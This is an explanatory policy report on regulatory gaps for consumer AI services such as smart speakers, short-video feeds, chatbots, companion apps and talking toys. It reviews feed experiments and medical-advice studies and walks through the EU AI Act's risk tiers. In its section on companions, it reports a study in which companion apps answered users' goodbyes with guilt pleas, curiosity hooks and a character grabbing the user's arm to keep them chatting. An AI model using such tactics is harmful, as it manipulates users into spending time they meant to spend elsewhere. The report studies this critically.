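# Regulatory gaps for consumer AI services and options for closing them

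## Consumer AI services and the forms oversight can take

A consumer AI service is an AI system that people use directly in private life, usually for free or for a cheap subscription. Examples include voice assistants, video feeds and chatbots. When a bank scores loan applicants with AI, a professional stands between the system and the applicant, and a financial regulator supervises the bank. Consumer AI services usually have no such intermediary or supervisor. In most countries, no authority examines them before release, and the rules that apply afterwards depend on whether the law classifies them as products, online platforms, speech or something else. A regulatory gap exists where the rules don't cover a risk, or where the people who should apply them fail to catch it.

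Five examples cover most of the range of consumer AI services: a smart-speaker assistant such as Amazon's Alexa, a short-video feed such as TikTok's, a general chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, a companion app (a chatbot that its maker built or markets to keep up a personal or emotional relationship with the user), and a talking toy (a doll or stuffed animal that uses a chatbot to hold conversations). A legal concept that fits one of these services may not fit another, even when both run on the same model.

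### How the five services work

A smart speaker keeps its microphone on but transmits nothing most of the time. Software on the device compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of a wake word such as "Alexa". According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the device does not store audio or send it to the company's data centres until it detects that pattern or someone presses a button. A light or tone then signals that recording has begun, and the device streams the sound to the data centres. Programs there convert the speech to text, work out the request, and answer it or carry out an action such as switching off a lamp. The speaker then plays the reply.

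The detector sometimes mistakes another sound for the wake word, which Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* call a "false wake". A second check in the cloud is meant to catch these errors, but by then some audio has already left the house. Amazon notes that users can review and delete what the device sent. Some features also let people talk to the assistant without a wake word. All of this depends on software that the company can change remotely, sometimes by accident. The Regulatory Review's *Hey Siri, Are You Regulated?* recounts how Google confirmed in 2020 that a faulty update had made its Home speakers record conversations. The hardware is changing too. The devices that Amazon (2026) announced in October include a speaker with a camera, which lets Alexa recognise a cereal box and help the owner reorder it.

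A short-video feed is a recommender system, software that chooses and orders what each user sees. It first narrows a catalogue of many millions of clips to perhaps a few hundred candidates, such as clips that people with similar habits watched. It then predicts whether the user will watch each candidate to the end, replay it, like it, comment on it or share it. Finally, it combines these predictions into a score and shows the clips in order of score. Engineers call this engagement ranking because the score measures expected activity. The user's actual reactions become data for the next round.

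The item expected to generate the most activity may not be the most valuable to the user. In an invented example, a woman opens her feed and the system has two candidate items left.

| | Clip A: how to sharpen a kitchen knife | Clip B: two drivers quarrel in a car park |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she watches past the opening | 50% | 80% |
| Expected seconds if she does | 40 | 45 |
| Predicted watch time | 0.5 × 40 = 20 seconds | 0.8 × 45 = 36 seconds |
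| Her own rating, if someone asked her the next day | 8 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 |

Suppose a feed predicts that a user will watch a knife lesson (clip A) for 20 seconds and a quarrel (clip B) for 36, although she would rate the lesson 8 and the quarrel 3. If the feed ranks by predicted watch time, it puts the quarrel first. Her ratings have no influence because nobody asked for them. If she then watches the quarrel, similar clips will score higher tomorrow. The provider could survey some users, use their answers to predict everyone else's ratings, and add the ratings to the score with a weight of *w* seconds per rating point. Clip A would then score 20 + 8*w* and clip B 36 + 3*w*, so the lesson would rank first once *w* exceeded 3.2. At a weight of 3, the quarrel would still lead by 45 to 44. The order therefore depends on a weight set inside the company, which nobody can determine by looking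 at the feed.

A general chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time by calculating which fragments are likely to come next. Besides the user's latest message, the model's input includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the provider), the conversation so far, and often some stored facts about the user, which providers call memory. All of it has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Many providers also run safety filters, separate programs that check the user's message and the draft reply and block content such as instructions for self-harm.

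Berrick and Gray (2025), in *Concepts in AI Governance*, distinguish between personalisation and personality, both of which these components make possible. Personalisation adapts the service to one user's history and preferences. Meta's assistant, for example, can store that a user is vegan and apply this to later recipe suggestions. Personality is the set of human-like traits that the service displays to anyone, such as humour or warmth. For example, in published instructions, Anthropic told one version of its chatbot Claude never to open a reply by praising the question. Personalisation and personality often occur together, but they raise different legal problems. Personalisation needs personal data and so raises privacy law issues, whereas a chatbot with no memory can still have a personality that makes people dependent on it.

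A companion app uses the same parts with different settings. Its system prompt describes a character with a name, a past and a manner of speaking, and its memory stores the things a friend would be expected to know. A talking toy combines the parts of a smart speaker and a chatbot. It has a microphone and a loudspeaker, speech recognition and a language model that usually run in the cloud, and instructions written for children. Older talking toys recited prewritten lines, but *AI Is Moving Into Physical Products, And Out of Regulatory Reach* (Steinberg, 2025) describes new ones that respond to the child and adapt. In all three services, a provider can change the behaviour of every copy in use by rewriting a paragraph of instructions, without changing how the toy looks.

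### How many people use them

In February 2026, 35% of US adults had a smart speaker, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker*. In August, the market researcher Parks Associates reported that half of US internet households own a smart speaker or smart display (Advanced Television, *Research*, 2026). The second figure is higher partly because it counts households, excludes homes without internet and includes devices with screens. Amazon cites "hundreds of millions of customers" worldwide for its new Alexa but does not define a customer.

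The nearest figure for short-video feeds covers all social media. Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026) draws on an online survey of 2,050 people aged 12 and over in January 2026, and Urban Insite reports its finding that 85% of Americans in that age range use social media. Because short-video feeds are only part of social media, 85% is best read as an upper limit on their use.

Chatbots have grown fastest. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the number at 1.2 billion by 29 September. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 44% used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier, and that about a quarter used some chatbot every day.

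Companionship is harder to count because people also seek it from general chatbots. One in ten adults in the same survey used chatbots for emotional support, and a smaller share used them for companionship. About one in ten or fewer used Character.ai, an app known for its invented characters. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed only adults, so their figures leave out the teenagers who figure in much of the debate about companion apps. They asked about AI speakers, doorbells, vacuum cleaners and thermostats in the home, but not toys. Large companies have entered the toy market too, with OpenAI and the toymaker Mattel announcing a partnership in 2025. Toys are also hard to separate from speakers, since Amazon sells a children's version of its cheapest Echo.

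Most of these people pay little or nothing. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (3 December 2026), a Chinese news item relaying a Bloomberg report, put ChatGPT's paying users at more than 100 million out of more than 1.2 billion, or roughly one in twelve. Advertising helps fund the service for the rest. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's advertisements, which the system selects to suit the current conversation, had reached a yearly rate of $1 billion in revenue by the end of August. Feeds have long made money from advertising, which gives a provider a reason to want longer and more frequent use. Berrick and Gray observe that chatbot companies, too, recognise that personalisation lengthens sessions.

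This growth has been so fast that at least one careful judgement that rules could wait is now out of date. In a 2019 conference paper summarised in The Regulatory Review, René Arnold and co-authors found that people used voice assistants mainly for music, searches and calls, and concluded that immediate legislation might be unnecessary. They also warned, three years before ChatGPT came out, that a major technical advance could bring rapid adoption before policymakers had time to respond.

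### The forms of oversight

Oversight of a product or service can take five forms, which differ mainly in when they act and in who has to prove what.

When a product needs approval before release, nobody may sell it until an authority gives permission. The maker has to supply the evidence, and if the evidence is poor, the product stays off the market.

Supervision in use begins once people have the product. An authority monitors it, demands documents, and can order changes or a withdrawal. Germany, for example, banned My Friend Cayla, an internet-connected doll, as an "illegal espionage apparatus".

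Penalties punish companies for breaking an existing rule. They deter a company only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds what the company gains from the breach. A €100 million fine with a 5% chance of detection deters no more than a guaranteed fine of €5 million.

The injured person has to bring the lawsuit, and normally has to show a harm, its cause and a legal ground for holding the company responsible. Lawsuits can bring compensation and, especially in the United States, make a company's internal documents public. They come late, and they work better for a serious injury to one person than for a slight harm to millions.

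Voluntary standards are rules that a company or an industry writes for itself. OpenAI, for instance, has promised that advertising will not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers will not see private conversations. A company may make such a promise sincerely and keep it, but it can also withdraw the promise, and outsiders have few ways to check whether it is being kept.

Medicines are subject to nearly all of these forms of oversight. The manufacturer tests a new drug on people in stages and submits the results, and the regulator approves it for a particular condition at a particular dose. A significant change to the formula needs new approval, and doctors and companies keep reporting suspected side effects while the drug is on sale.

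Oversight can be strict without requiring prior approval, as car regulation shows. In the European Union, an authority approves each type of car before sale. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a model meets federal safety standards, and the regulator tests cars afterwards and can order a recall. The American system works because the standards describe measurable tests, such as what happens to a dummy in a crash at a set speed, and because the regulator can act when a car fails them.

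The provider of a general chatbot typically chooses the tests, judges the results and sets the release date. It can replace the model the following month without anyone else's approval. Chatbots have no universally accepted equivalent of the car crash test. They also have no approved use to test against, since the same service drafts letters, answers questions about rashes and comforts the bereaved. Defining a use to test against is easier for a companion app or a toy, because its maker advertises a purpose. A recall would be simpler for a chatbot than for a car, because the provider can correct every copy within hours once someone with authority knows of a problem and orders the change.

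The comparison with drugs and cars does not settle how much oversight a chatbot needs. Statisticians can count the deaths that drugs and cars cause, while most conversations with a chatbot do no harm, and an approval procedure would delay useful services along with harmful ones. People disagree about how strong the evidence of harm is and whether it justifies more than the present rules.

### Four kinds of regulatory gap

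People who complain that a service is unregulated may have any of four situations in mind. The examples that follow are invented.

The simplest regulatory gap is the absence of any rule. For example, a companion app might answer every "good night" with a plea to stay a little longer, causing users to lose sleep. If the country's law doesn't cover how a chatbot may respond when users say goodbye, the app's maker has broken no rule and users have nowhere to take a complaint.

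Sometimes a rule exists but its definition leaves a service out. Suppose a law requires age checks on "services on which users share content with other users". It would cover a video feed but not a chatbot that discusses the same subjects with the same thirteen-year-old, because the chatbot involves no other user. Talking toys are a real example. Steinberg argues that US rules sort technology into products, services and apps, while an AI toy is all three. The Consumer Product Safety Commission looks for physical hazards such as sharp edges and has no framework for psychological ones. The Federal Trade Commission can punish deception, and the federal children's privacy law protects the data of under-13s, but neither sets standards for what a toy may say to a child.

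A rule can also fit the service perfectly and go unenforced. For example, a law might require makers of talking toys to delete recordings of children after thirty days, but the responsible agency might have only four inspectors, who also deal with prams, fireworks and bicycle helmets. If the agency opened no cases about recordings in five years, companies would notice the lack of enforcement.

The remaining kind of gap is a lack of visibility, where a rule applies and the regulator is willing to enforce it but cannot find out what the service does. Suppose a law prohibits feeds from showing minors long runs of videos about extreme dieting. An inspector scrolls through a test account for an hour and sees no dieting videos, while a fifteen-year-old with a different viewing history sees forty that evening. The only complete record of both feeds is on the company's servers, and by the time the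 inspector obtains a court order, the company has changed how it ranks videos.

Each gap needs a different remedy. A missing rule requires legislation, and a narrow definition requires redrafting or a court willing to interpret it broadly. Weak enforcement requires staff and money, or a right for injured people to sue. Poor visibility requires data access and audits, which are structured examinations of a system by someone other than the team that built it. A second, stricter ban would not solve the dieting case, because the inspector would still be looking at football and cats.

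## The argument that oversight is too thin

Consumer organisations and many researchers argue that public authorities pay too little attention to consumer AI services. Their argument has four premises:

1. Very large numbers of people use the services.
2. The services can cause harm that users cannot detect or avoid.
3. No public body routinely examines how the services treat their users.
4. Competition, reputation and lawsuits do not make up for the lack of examination.

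If all four premises are true, some harm continues because the people who suffer it don't know about it and the companies that could find out have little reason to look. The argument needs all four. A service with a hundred users can do little damage, and users who notice a harm can leave. If an inspector already checked the service, or if rivals and courts reliably punished bad behaviour, new oversight would add cost for little gain. The argument also doesn't establish that any particular remedy is right, since someone could accept all of it and still think the available rules would do more damage than the services.

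### Wide use

ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users. According to an article by Clovia Hamilton and co-authors, summarised in The Regulatory Review, about half of US adults use voice assistants, and many of them are unaware of the risks.

A harm that affects a tiny share of users can still affect many people if the service is large enough. Suppose a chatbot with 1.2 billion users gives dangerous advice to one user in 100,000 each year. That would be 12,000 people a year, yet a typical user could ask everyone she knows and never hear of a case.

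The same multiplication applies to benefits, which is the best objection to relying heavily on these figures. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, treats wide adoption as evidence that the services are good for people. In its *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, Daniel Castro points out that people tell pollsters they worry about their data but keep using, and even paying for, services that remember them. He concludes that the practical benefits outweigh an abstract anxiety. Adoption shows that people expect to gain from a service, but it is weaker evidence about harms they cannot see, so the argument depends heavily on whether such harms exist.

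### Harm from feeds

Heavy users of a hostile feed may be angrier than other people because the feed makes them angry or because angry people seek out hostile feeds. To separate the two explanations, researchers can change the feed for a randomly chosen part of a group and then compare that part with the rest.

Academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran a test of this kind during the 2020 US election. They moved a random sample of consenting users from the normal feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reported that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy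 content on both platforms. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. After this and related experiments, the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* concluded that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization."

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter, now X, to find out what its engagement ranking selects and whether users want it. They recruited 806 US users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

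The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Hostility towards the opposing political side was 0.24 SD higher, and readers felt 0.17 SD worse about that side after reading the ranked tweets. Readers did not prefer the political tweets the ranking chose. Ranking by what people said they wanted to see reduced the anger and hostility, although it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

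The knife lesson and the car-park quarrel used invented numbers to illustrate the gap between what people click on and what they value. The audit found this gap in a real feed, at least for political posts. But it measured reactions to single tweets, so it cannot show whether the irritation lasted.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes a later, longer experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed an extension that reordered their feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days with a normal feed, one group spent a week with flagged posts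 pushed far down, and another spent a week with extra flagged posts. Each group had its own control group, whose feed stayed the same.

The researchers measured feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Removing most of the flagged posts warmed these feelings by 2.1 degrees, and adding more cooled them by 2.5 degrees. Both effects were small, and the uncertainty range for the first was 0.15 to about 4 degrees. Piccardi and co-authors compare the effects with roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Anger and sadness also changed by about four or five points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but the researchers could no longer detect those changes after the experiment.

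About 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and most of the rest guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. Few people seem able to tell how someone has ordered their feed. Time spent, reposts and likes also did not change significantly. A platform might therefore be able to reduce this kind of content without losing much engagement, although a bigger study could still find a small loss.

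These researchers wrote their own ranking rule, so their experiment shows how a feed can affect people but not what X's own algorithm does. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested that algorithm in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks, and paid them to stay on it. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default.

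Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted a combined index of their opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect, even though that part of the experiment had three times as many participants. Neither switch affected party loyalty, dislike of the other party or wellbeing.

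The asymmetry probably comes from the accounts that people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began following those activists, whose posts would then keep appearing in a chronological feed. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore keeps part of its effect, which may also be why the Facebook and Instagram experiment found no change in attitudes. Gauthier and co-authors caution that the minority who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may differ from other users in ways that nobody measured, such as a stronger wish for control.

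The experiments conflict on whether changing a feed affects hostility between parties. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect, whereas Guess and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues did not. The most plausible reason is that Piccardi's team removed about nine-tenths of one kind of post, while switching to a chronological feed changes the whole mix of posts, including the amount of news, entertainment and politics. Differences in platform and year may also matter. None of the four studies tested a short-video feed, so applying their results to TikTok requires assuming that they hold for short video.

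These effects also may not count as harm. In a free country, a newspaper has the right to make its readers more conservative or more liberal. The worry about feeds is that their influence is hidden, since readers know roughly where a newspaper stands but have no similar knowledge of a ranking formula. People who put little weight on hidden influence will find the feed experiments unimpressive, because the measured changes are modest and the only direct test of wellbeing found no change.

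### Harm from assistants and companions

With a voice assistant or chatbot, the more obvious danger is a wrong answer. A spoken reply makes this worse because the user hears one answer and has no list of alternatives to compare it with. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore et al., 2018), 54 people described medical problems to Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant in their own words, then said what they would do next. They reached a decision in only 168 of 394 attempts. In 49 of those cases the action could have harmed a patient, and in 27 it could have been fatal.

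The assistants in that experiment matched questions to stored answers or web pages, and today's are much more capable. A later test suggests that better models solve only part of the problem. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot or any other source they chose. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the comparison group. Chatbot users left out details that mattered or failed to pick the right suggestion from the reply. The models, such as GPT-4o, are already old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. But the study shows why a provider's own test of a model can miss what happens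 when ordinary people use it.

Both studies used invented cases, so nobody was harmed. Outside a laboratory, people usually ask medical questions because they don't know the answer, so they have difficulty spotting a mistake that is stated confidently.

Companion apps raise a different concern, that they may manipulate their users' feelings. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps, 200 times per app, each time holding a short conversation and then announcing that it was leaving. Two of them read the replies and looked for tactics such as inducing guilt ("I exist solely for you"), hinting at something interesting still to come, or having the character grab the user's arm.

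Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one such tactic, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The researchers found none on the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish. These figures cover only replies to goodbyes, and many users close the app without saying one. In separate data from real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a goodbye, depending on the service. If those rates applied to the five apps, about one in 23 to one in 12 conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye.

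To test whether the tactics work, the same researchers had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion they had built. After 15 minutes, each person sent a farewell, received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could then leave or keep chatting. On average, people who received the neutral reply sent 0.23 more messages, compared with 3.6 for those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing".

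De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as 14 times more engagement, which amounts to about three more messages and 80 more seconds. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. A second experiment with 1,160 people confirmed the effect of the curiosity line, which was just as strong after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

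The experiments covered only single sessions between a chatbot and people new to it, so they cannot show how a year of such farewells would affect a lonely person. A delay of a minute or two is hardly an injury. But the experiments do show that a provider can get people to use a chatbot more without giving them anything they enjoy.

The best objection to the evidence as a whole is that it consists of small effects and invented cases, while the fears are large. ITIF describes a "privacy panic cycle" in which each new technology prompts predictions of surveillance and manipulation that mostly don't come true. In the 2000s, campaigners called the radio tags in shop goods "spy chips", but the tags ended up in toll passes, hotel keys and contactless cards. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming the worst, but it is imperfect because the critics of radio tags were predicting what companies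 might do later, whereas De Freitas and co-authors recorded what five apps were already doing.

### The lack of routine examination

Few federal rules in the United States apply to voice technology, according to The Regulatory Review. The Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, has published advice on how people can protect their privacy from voice assistants. This leaves much of the work of protecting privacy to users, who know least about what the device is doing.

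Academics ran all the tests described above, and most had to work from outside the company. Gauthier's team contacted more than 13,000 people through a polling firm to get fewer than 5,000 participants, and had to take most participants' word that they had stayed on the assigned feed. X could also have changed its algorithm during the study without telling the team. Piccardi's team had no access to X's stock of posts, so it took the hostile posts it wanted to add to one participant's feed from the feeds of others. Studies like these depend on someone having the idea and the money, and they often appear two or three years after the events. Companies have no duty to respond to findings they dislike.

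Most of the economy works without routine examination, which is the obvious objection to calls for more oversight. Officials don't check every restaurant meal or piano lesson, but step in when someone complains. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, and it works well wherever customers can recognise the fault. They will complain about a leaking kettle, but someone whose feed has made her slightly colder towards her neighbours won't report it because she can't tell that anything is wrong.

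The premise also needs qualifying in Europe, where the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates. That duty covers feeds far better than companion apps and toys.

### Competition, reputation and lawsuits

If users disliked manipulation and could recognise it, companies that manipulated them would lose customers, and a regulator would have little to do. De Freitas and colleagues tested part of this reasoning by showing 1,137 US adults a short exchange with an invented companion app and asking how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows their answers alongside the number of messages people sent in the earlier chat experiment.

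| Companion's reply to "goodbye" | Further messages sent, on average | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 1.46 | 60 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 0.93 | 70 |
| Character grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |

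Pleading and grabbing made people much more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it. Hinting that there was more to say kept people in the conversation longest. These people rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but their intention to stop using the app was not statistically different from that of people who read the neutral farewell. A company that followed these incentives would drop the pleading and grabbing but keep the hint, and its users would continue to lose time they had meant to spend elsewhere.

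These answers were about an imaginary app, and real customers may behave differently. Defenders of competition can also point out that Flourish's replies contained no manipulation, so anyone put off by the other apps could choose it instead. But to choose it for that reason, people would need to know how each app behaves at the end of a conversation, and they learn that only after they start using it.

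Economists' standard example of a market where only the seller knows the quality is used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer an average price. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the bad cars remain. *The Trust Constraint on Personalized AI*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre sceptical of new AI rules, applies this account to chatbots. Providers know what they store, how long they keep it and whether they train new models on it, but users have no practical way to check. Careful providers may therefore earn no reward for their care.

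ICLE expects reputation and contracts to correct much of this. That argument is most convincing for business customers, which can demand written commitments and hire people to verify them. A consumer who downloads a free companion app has no such bargaining power.

Lawsuits remain as a check, and courts do reach some of the most serious cases. Families have sued chatbot companies over deaths, and users have sued platforms over addiction. The feed experiments show why courts miss slight, widespread harms. Piccardi and colleagues could detect a two-degree change only by comparing hundreds of people with hundreds of others. No single participant could have shown that the feed had changed her feelings, and no lawyer would have taken the case.

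### The case for relying on existing law

Opponents of new rules argue that existing law already covers the real harms from consumer AI services, that personalisation is valuable, and that legislators who act early will design the rules badly. They do not usually claim that the services are harmless.

ICLE argues that American consumer protection statutes already cover AI, because they prohibit unfair and deceptive practices in general terms and make no exception for it. A company that misrepresents what it does with recordings, or breaks a public promise about them, is already liable. The Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies that changed their data terms after collecting the data. ICLE says the difficulty with personalised AI is that users have trouble seeing whether a company complies, "not a lack of legal tools". Its remedy is clear disclosure of what data a provider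 collects, how long it keeps the data and whether it uses them for training, together with a real choice for users and a legal guarantee that providers keep their promises.

Castro defends personalisation with the economist Herbert Simon's idea that a wealth of information makes attention scarce. Nobody can compare every film, route or product, so a service that narrows the options well gives people more practical control over their lives, and they remain free to ignore its suggestions. By 2016, recommendations accounted for more than 80% of what people watched on Netflix. ICLE also argues that personalisation can improve safety. A chatbot that has no information about its user has to guess why someone is asking about, say, lethal doses, and will sometimes refuse a nurse and help a person in danger. A rule restricting chatbots' memory could make such mistakes more common.

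Some of this evidence does not fully support the conclusions drawn from it. A high share of viewing from recommendations shows that people accept what a service offers first, but not necessarily that they prefer it. Milli and colleagues found that what people engage with can differ from what they say they want. ICLE also cites an estimate that workers are 33% more productive in each hour they use generative AI. That is a strong reason to want good assistants in offices, but weak evidence about companion apps used by teenagers.

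Those who worry about early rules point to Europe's experience. According to ITIF, investment in young European technology firms fell after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, while large companies with big legal departments coped better than small rivals. Firms have also launched some AI features in Europe late or in reduced form. ICLE expects any rule about a system's architecture to go wrong, because officials cannot know in advance how a fast-changing technology ought to work. Castro recommends rules that "regulate harmful outcomes, not memory, learning, or personalization itself."

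Punishing outcomes is an attractive principle, and it would not penalize a navigation app for remembering the way home. But the harms that the experiments suggest become visible only when someone compares large groups of users who received different versions of a service. Providers run such comparisons constantly, while outsiders can do so only with great effort. The policy therefore depends on information that existing consumer law does not routinely supply. Deception law is also limited here, because a chatbot's message that it wants to "say one more thing" contains no obvious lie.

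In 2019, René Arnold and co-authors made a more modest version of the same case, judging that legislation on voice assistants could wait. A survey from the same period, WIK's *Voice Assistants in Germany*, found that 26% of 3,184 consumers had used an assistant by the end of 2018, about the level that smartphones had reached five years after their first wave. Arnold and co-authors made their advice conditional on policymakers continuing to monitor what the assistants could do and how people used them, so even this argument against legislation needs a public body that collects the facts.

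### The 2021 report on the regulatory gap

European lawyers had meanwhile argued the opposite, based on the text of proposed laws. In December 2021 BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, published *The Regulatory Gap* (Helberger, Micklitz and Rott, 2021). The three legal scholars examined four bills that the European Commission had proposed for the digital economy: the Data Governance Act, the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. They concluded that the bills would do very little for consumers.

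Consumer law traditionally reserves special protection for groups such as children or people with disabilities. Helberger and co-authors start by arguing that anyone can be vulnerable to a company that observes their behaviour, designs the screen in front of them and adjusts it to their reactions. They call this digital vulnerability. It comes from the person's relationship with the company, so educated adults can be vulnerable too.

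The draft AI Act barely addressed this. None of its articles contained the word "consumer". It defined "users" as businesses and public bodies that operate AI systems, and expressly excluded people using AI in private life. It banned the exploitation of vulnerable people only where the victims belonged to a recognised group and the practice could cause physical or psychological harm. A system that led a healthy adult to overspend fell outside the ban. The scholars expected most exploitation to fall below that threshold.

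Systems that were neither banned nor listed as high-risk faced, at most, a transparency duty, such as telling people that they were talking to a machine. Helberger and colleagues doubted that this would help much, because people who know they are talking to a chatbot still can't tell from that whether its advice is sound or whose interests it serves. Beyond that, companies could adopt voluntary codes. The Commission explained that other manipulative practices could fall under "existing data protection, consumer protection and digital service legislation". ICLE later defended much the same position for the United States.

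One of the report's two objections to that position concerns remedies. Under the drafts, public authorities would enforce the four laws, and consumers would gain no new right to sue or claim compensation. Under the draft Digital Services Act, a user could complain to the national authority but a consumer organisation could not, and the authority did not have to say what it had done about the complaint.

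Helberger and co-authors also feared that a weak early rule would prevent stronger consumer protection later. The four bills were regulations meant to create uniform rules across the EU, and uniform rules can prevent member states from going further. If the AI Act counted as a complete treatment of manipulation by AI, a country that wanted to protect ordinary adults might no longer have the power to do so.

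They also noted that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were general, and that private European standards bodies would write the technical standards to fill in the details. The organisation representing consumers in that process could take part in the discussions but had no vote.

Their main recommendation was to leave the four bills largely unchanged. They asked the EU to state clearly that the bills did not limit consumer law, and then to add a provision against unfair digital practices to that law. They also wanted consumer organisations to be able to bring collective actions over breaches of the new laws.

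The report analysed drafts that legislators later changed. The final Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, which the draft had left to their discretion. Consumer organisations can now bring collective actions under both that law and the AI Act. The final laws kept the drafts' general structure, however, so it remains unclear what protects someone whose chatbot or toy falls into none of the regulated categories.

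## Risk tiers in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which the 2021 report examined in draft, came into force in August 2024. It has four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems whose use of AI must be disclosed, and everything else. A system's tier depends mainly on its intended purpose. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, this is the purpose the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, but software that uses the same technique to rank holiday videos is not.

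Most of the five example services have only disclosure duties, because the high-risk tier mainly covers dangerous products and decisions by institutions such as employers and police forces, not private conversation or entertainment.

| Service | Usual position | What could move it up |
|---|---|---|
| Smart-speaker assistant | Disclosure duties | Inferring emotions from the user's voice |
| Short-video feed | No specific duties for the ranking system | Manipulation serious enough to fall under a ban |
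| General chatbot | Disclosure duties | A provider offering it for a listed use, such as marking exams |
| Companion app | Disclosure duties | Inferring emotions from the user's voice or face |
| Talking toy | Disclosure duties | A possible fault that endangers the child |

### Prohibited practices

Article 5 bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Two of the bans could apply to any consumer AI service, whatever its purpose. The ban on manipulation has four conditions:

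1. The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. Its objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
3. People take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken".
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm".

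The other ban concerns systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not deception. These bans are wider in the final Act than in the draft that Helberger and co-authors criticised, which covered only physical and psychological harm. The Act's preamble now mentions financial interests and harm that accumulates over time, and an authority does not have to prove that the provider intended harm.

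Significant harm is still hard to prove. The "one more thing" hint that De Freitas and colleagues tested arguably meets the first three conditions, but losing about 80 seconds is hardly significant harm. To show that a year of these hints damages users' health, an authority would need a long comparison with similar people who used a different version. Because harm need only be "reasonably likely", the authority does not have to wait for an injury, but it still needs evidence of the likelihood, and the provider holds most of the data.

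A case involving children would be easier, since the Act lists age as a vulnerability. A lonely adult might not qualify, because the preamble's examples of a social or economic situation are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority.

The newest ban does not require proof of harm. It covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the part on sexual images to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to make such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. An authority can test a system by trying to produce the images. Legislators could write a similar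 ban for specific companion-app tactics, though they would first have to agree on which tactics are always wrong.

### The two routes to high-risk status

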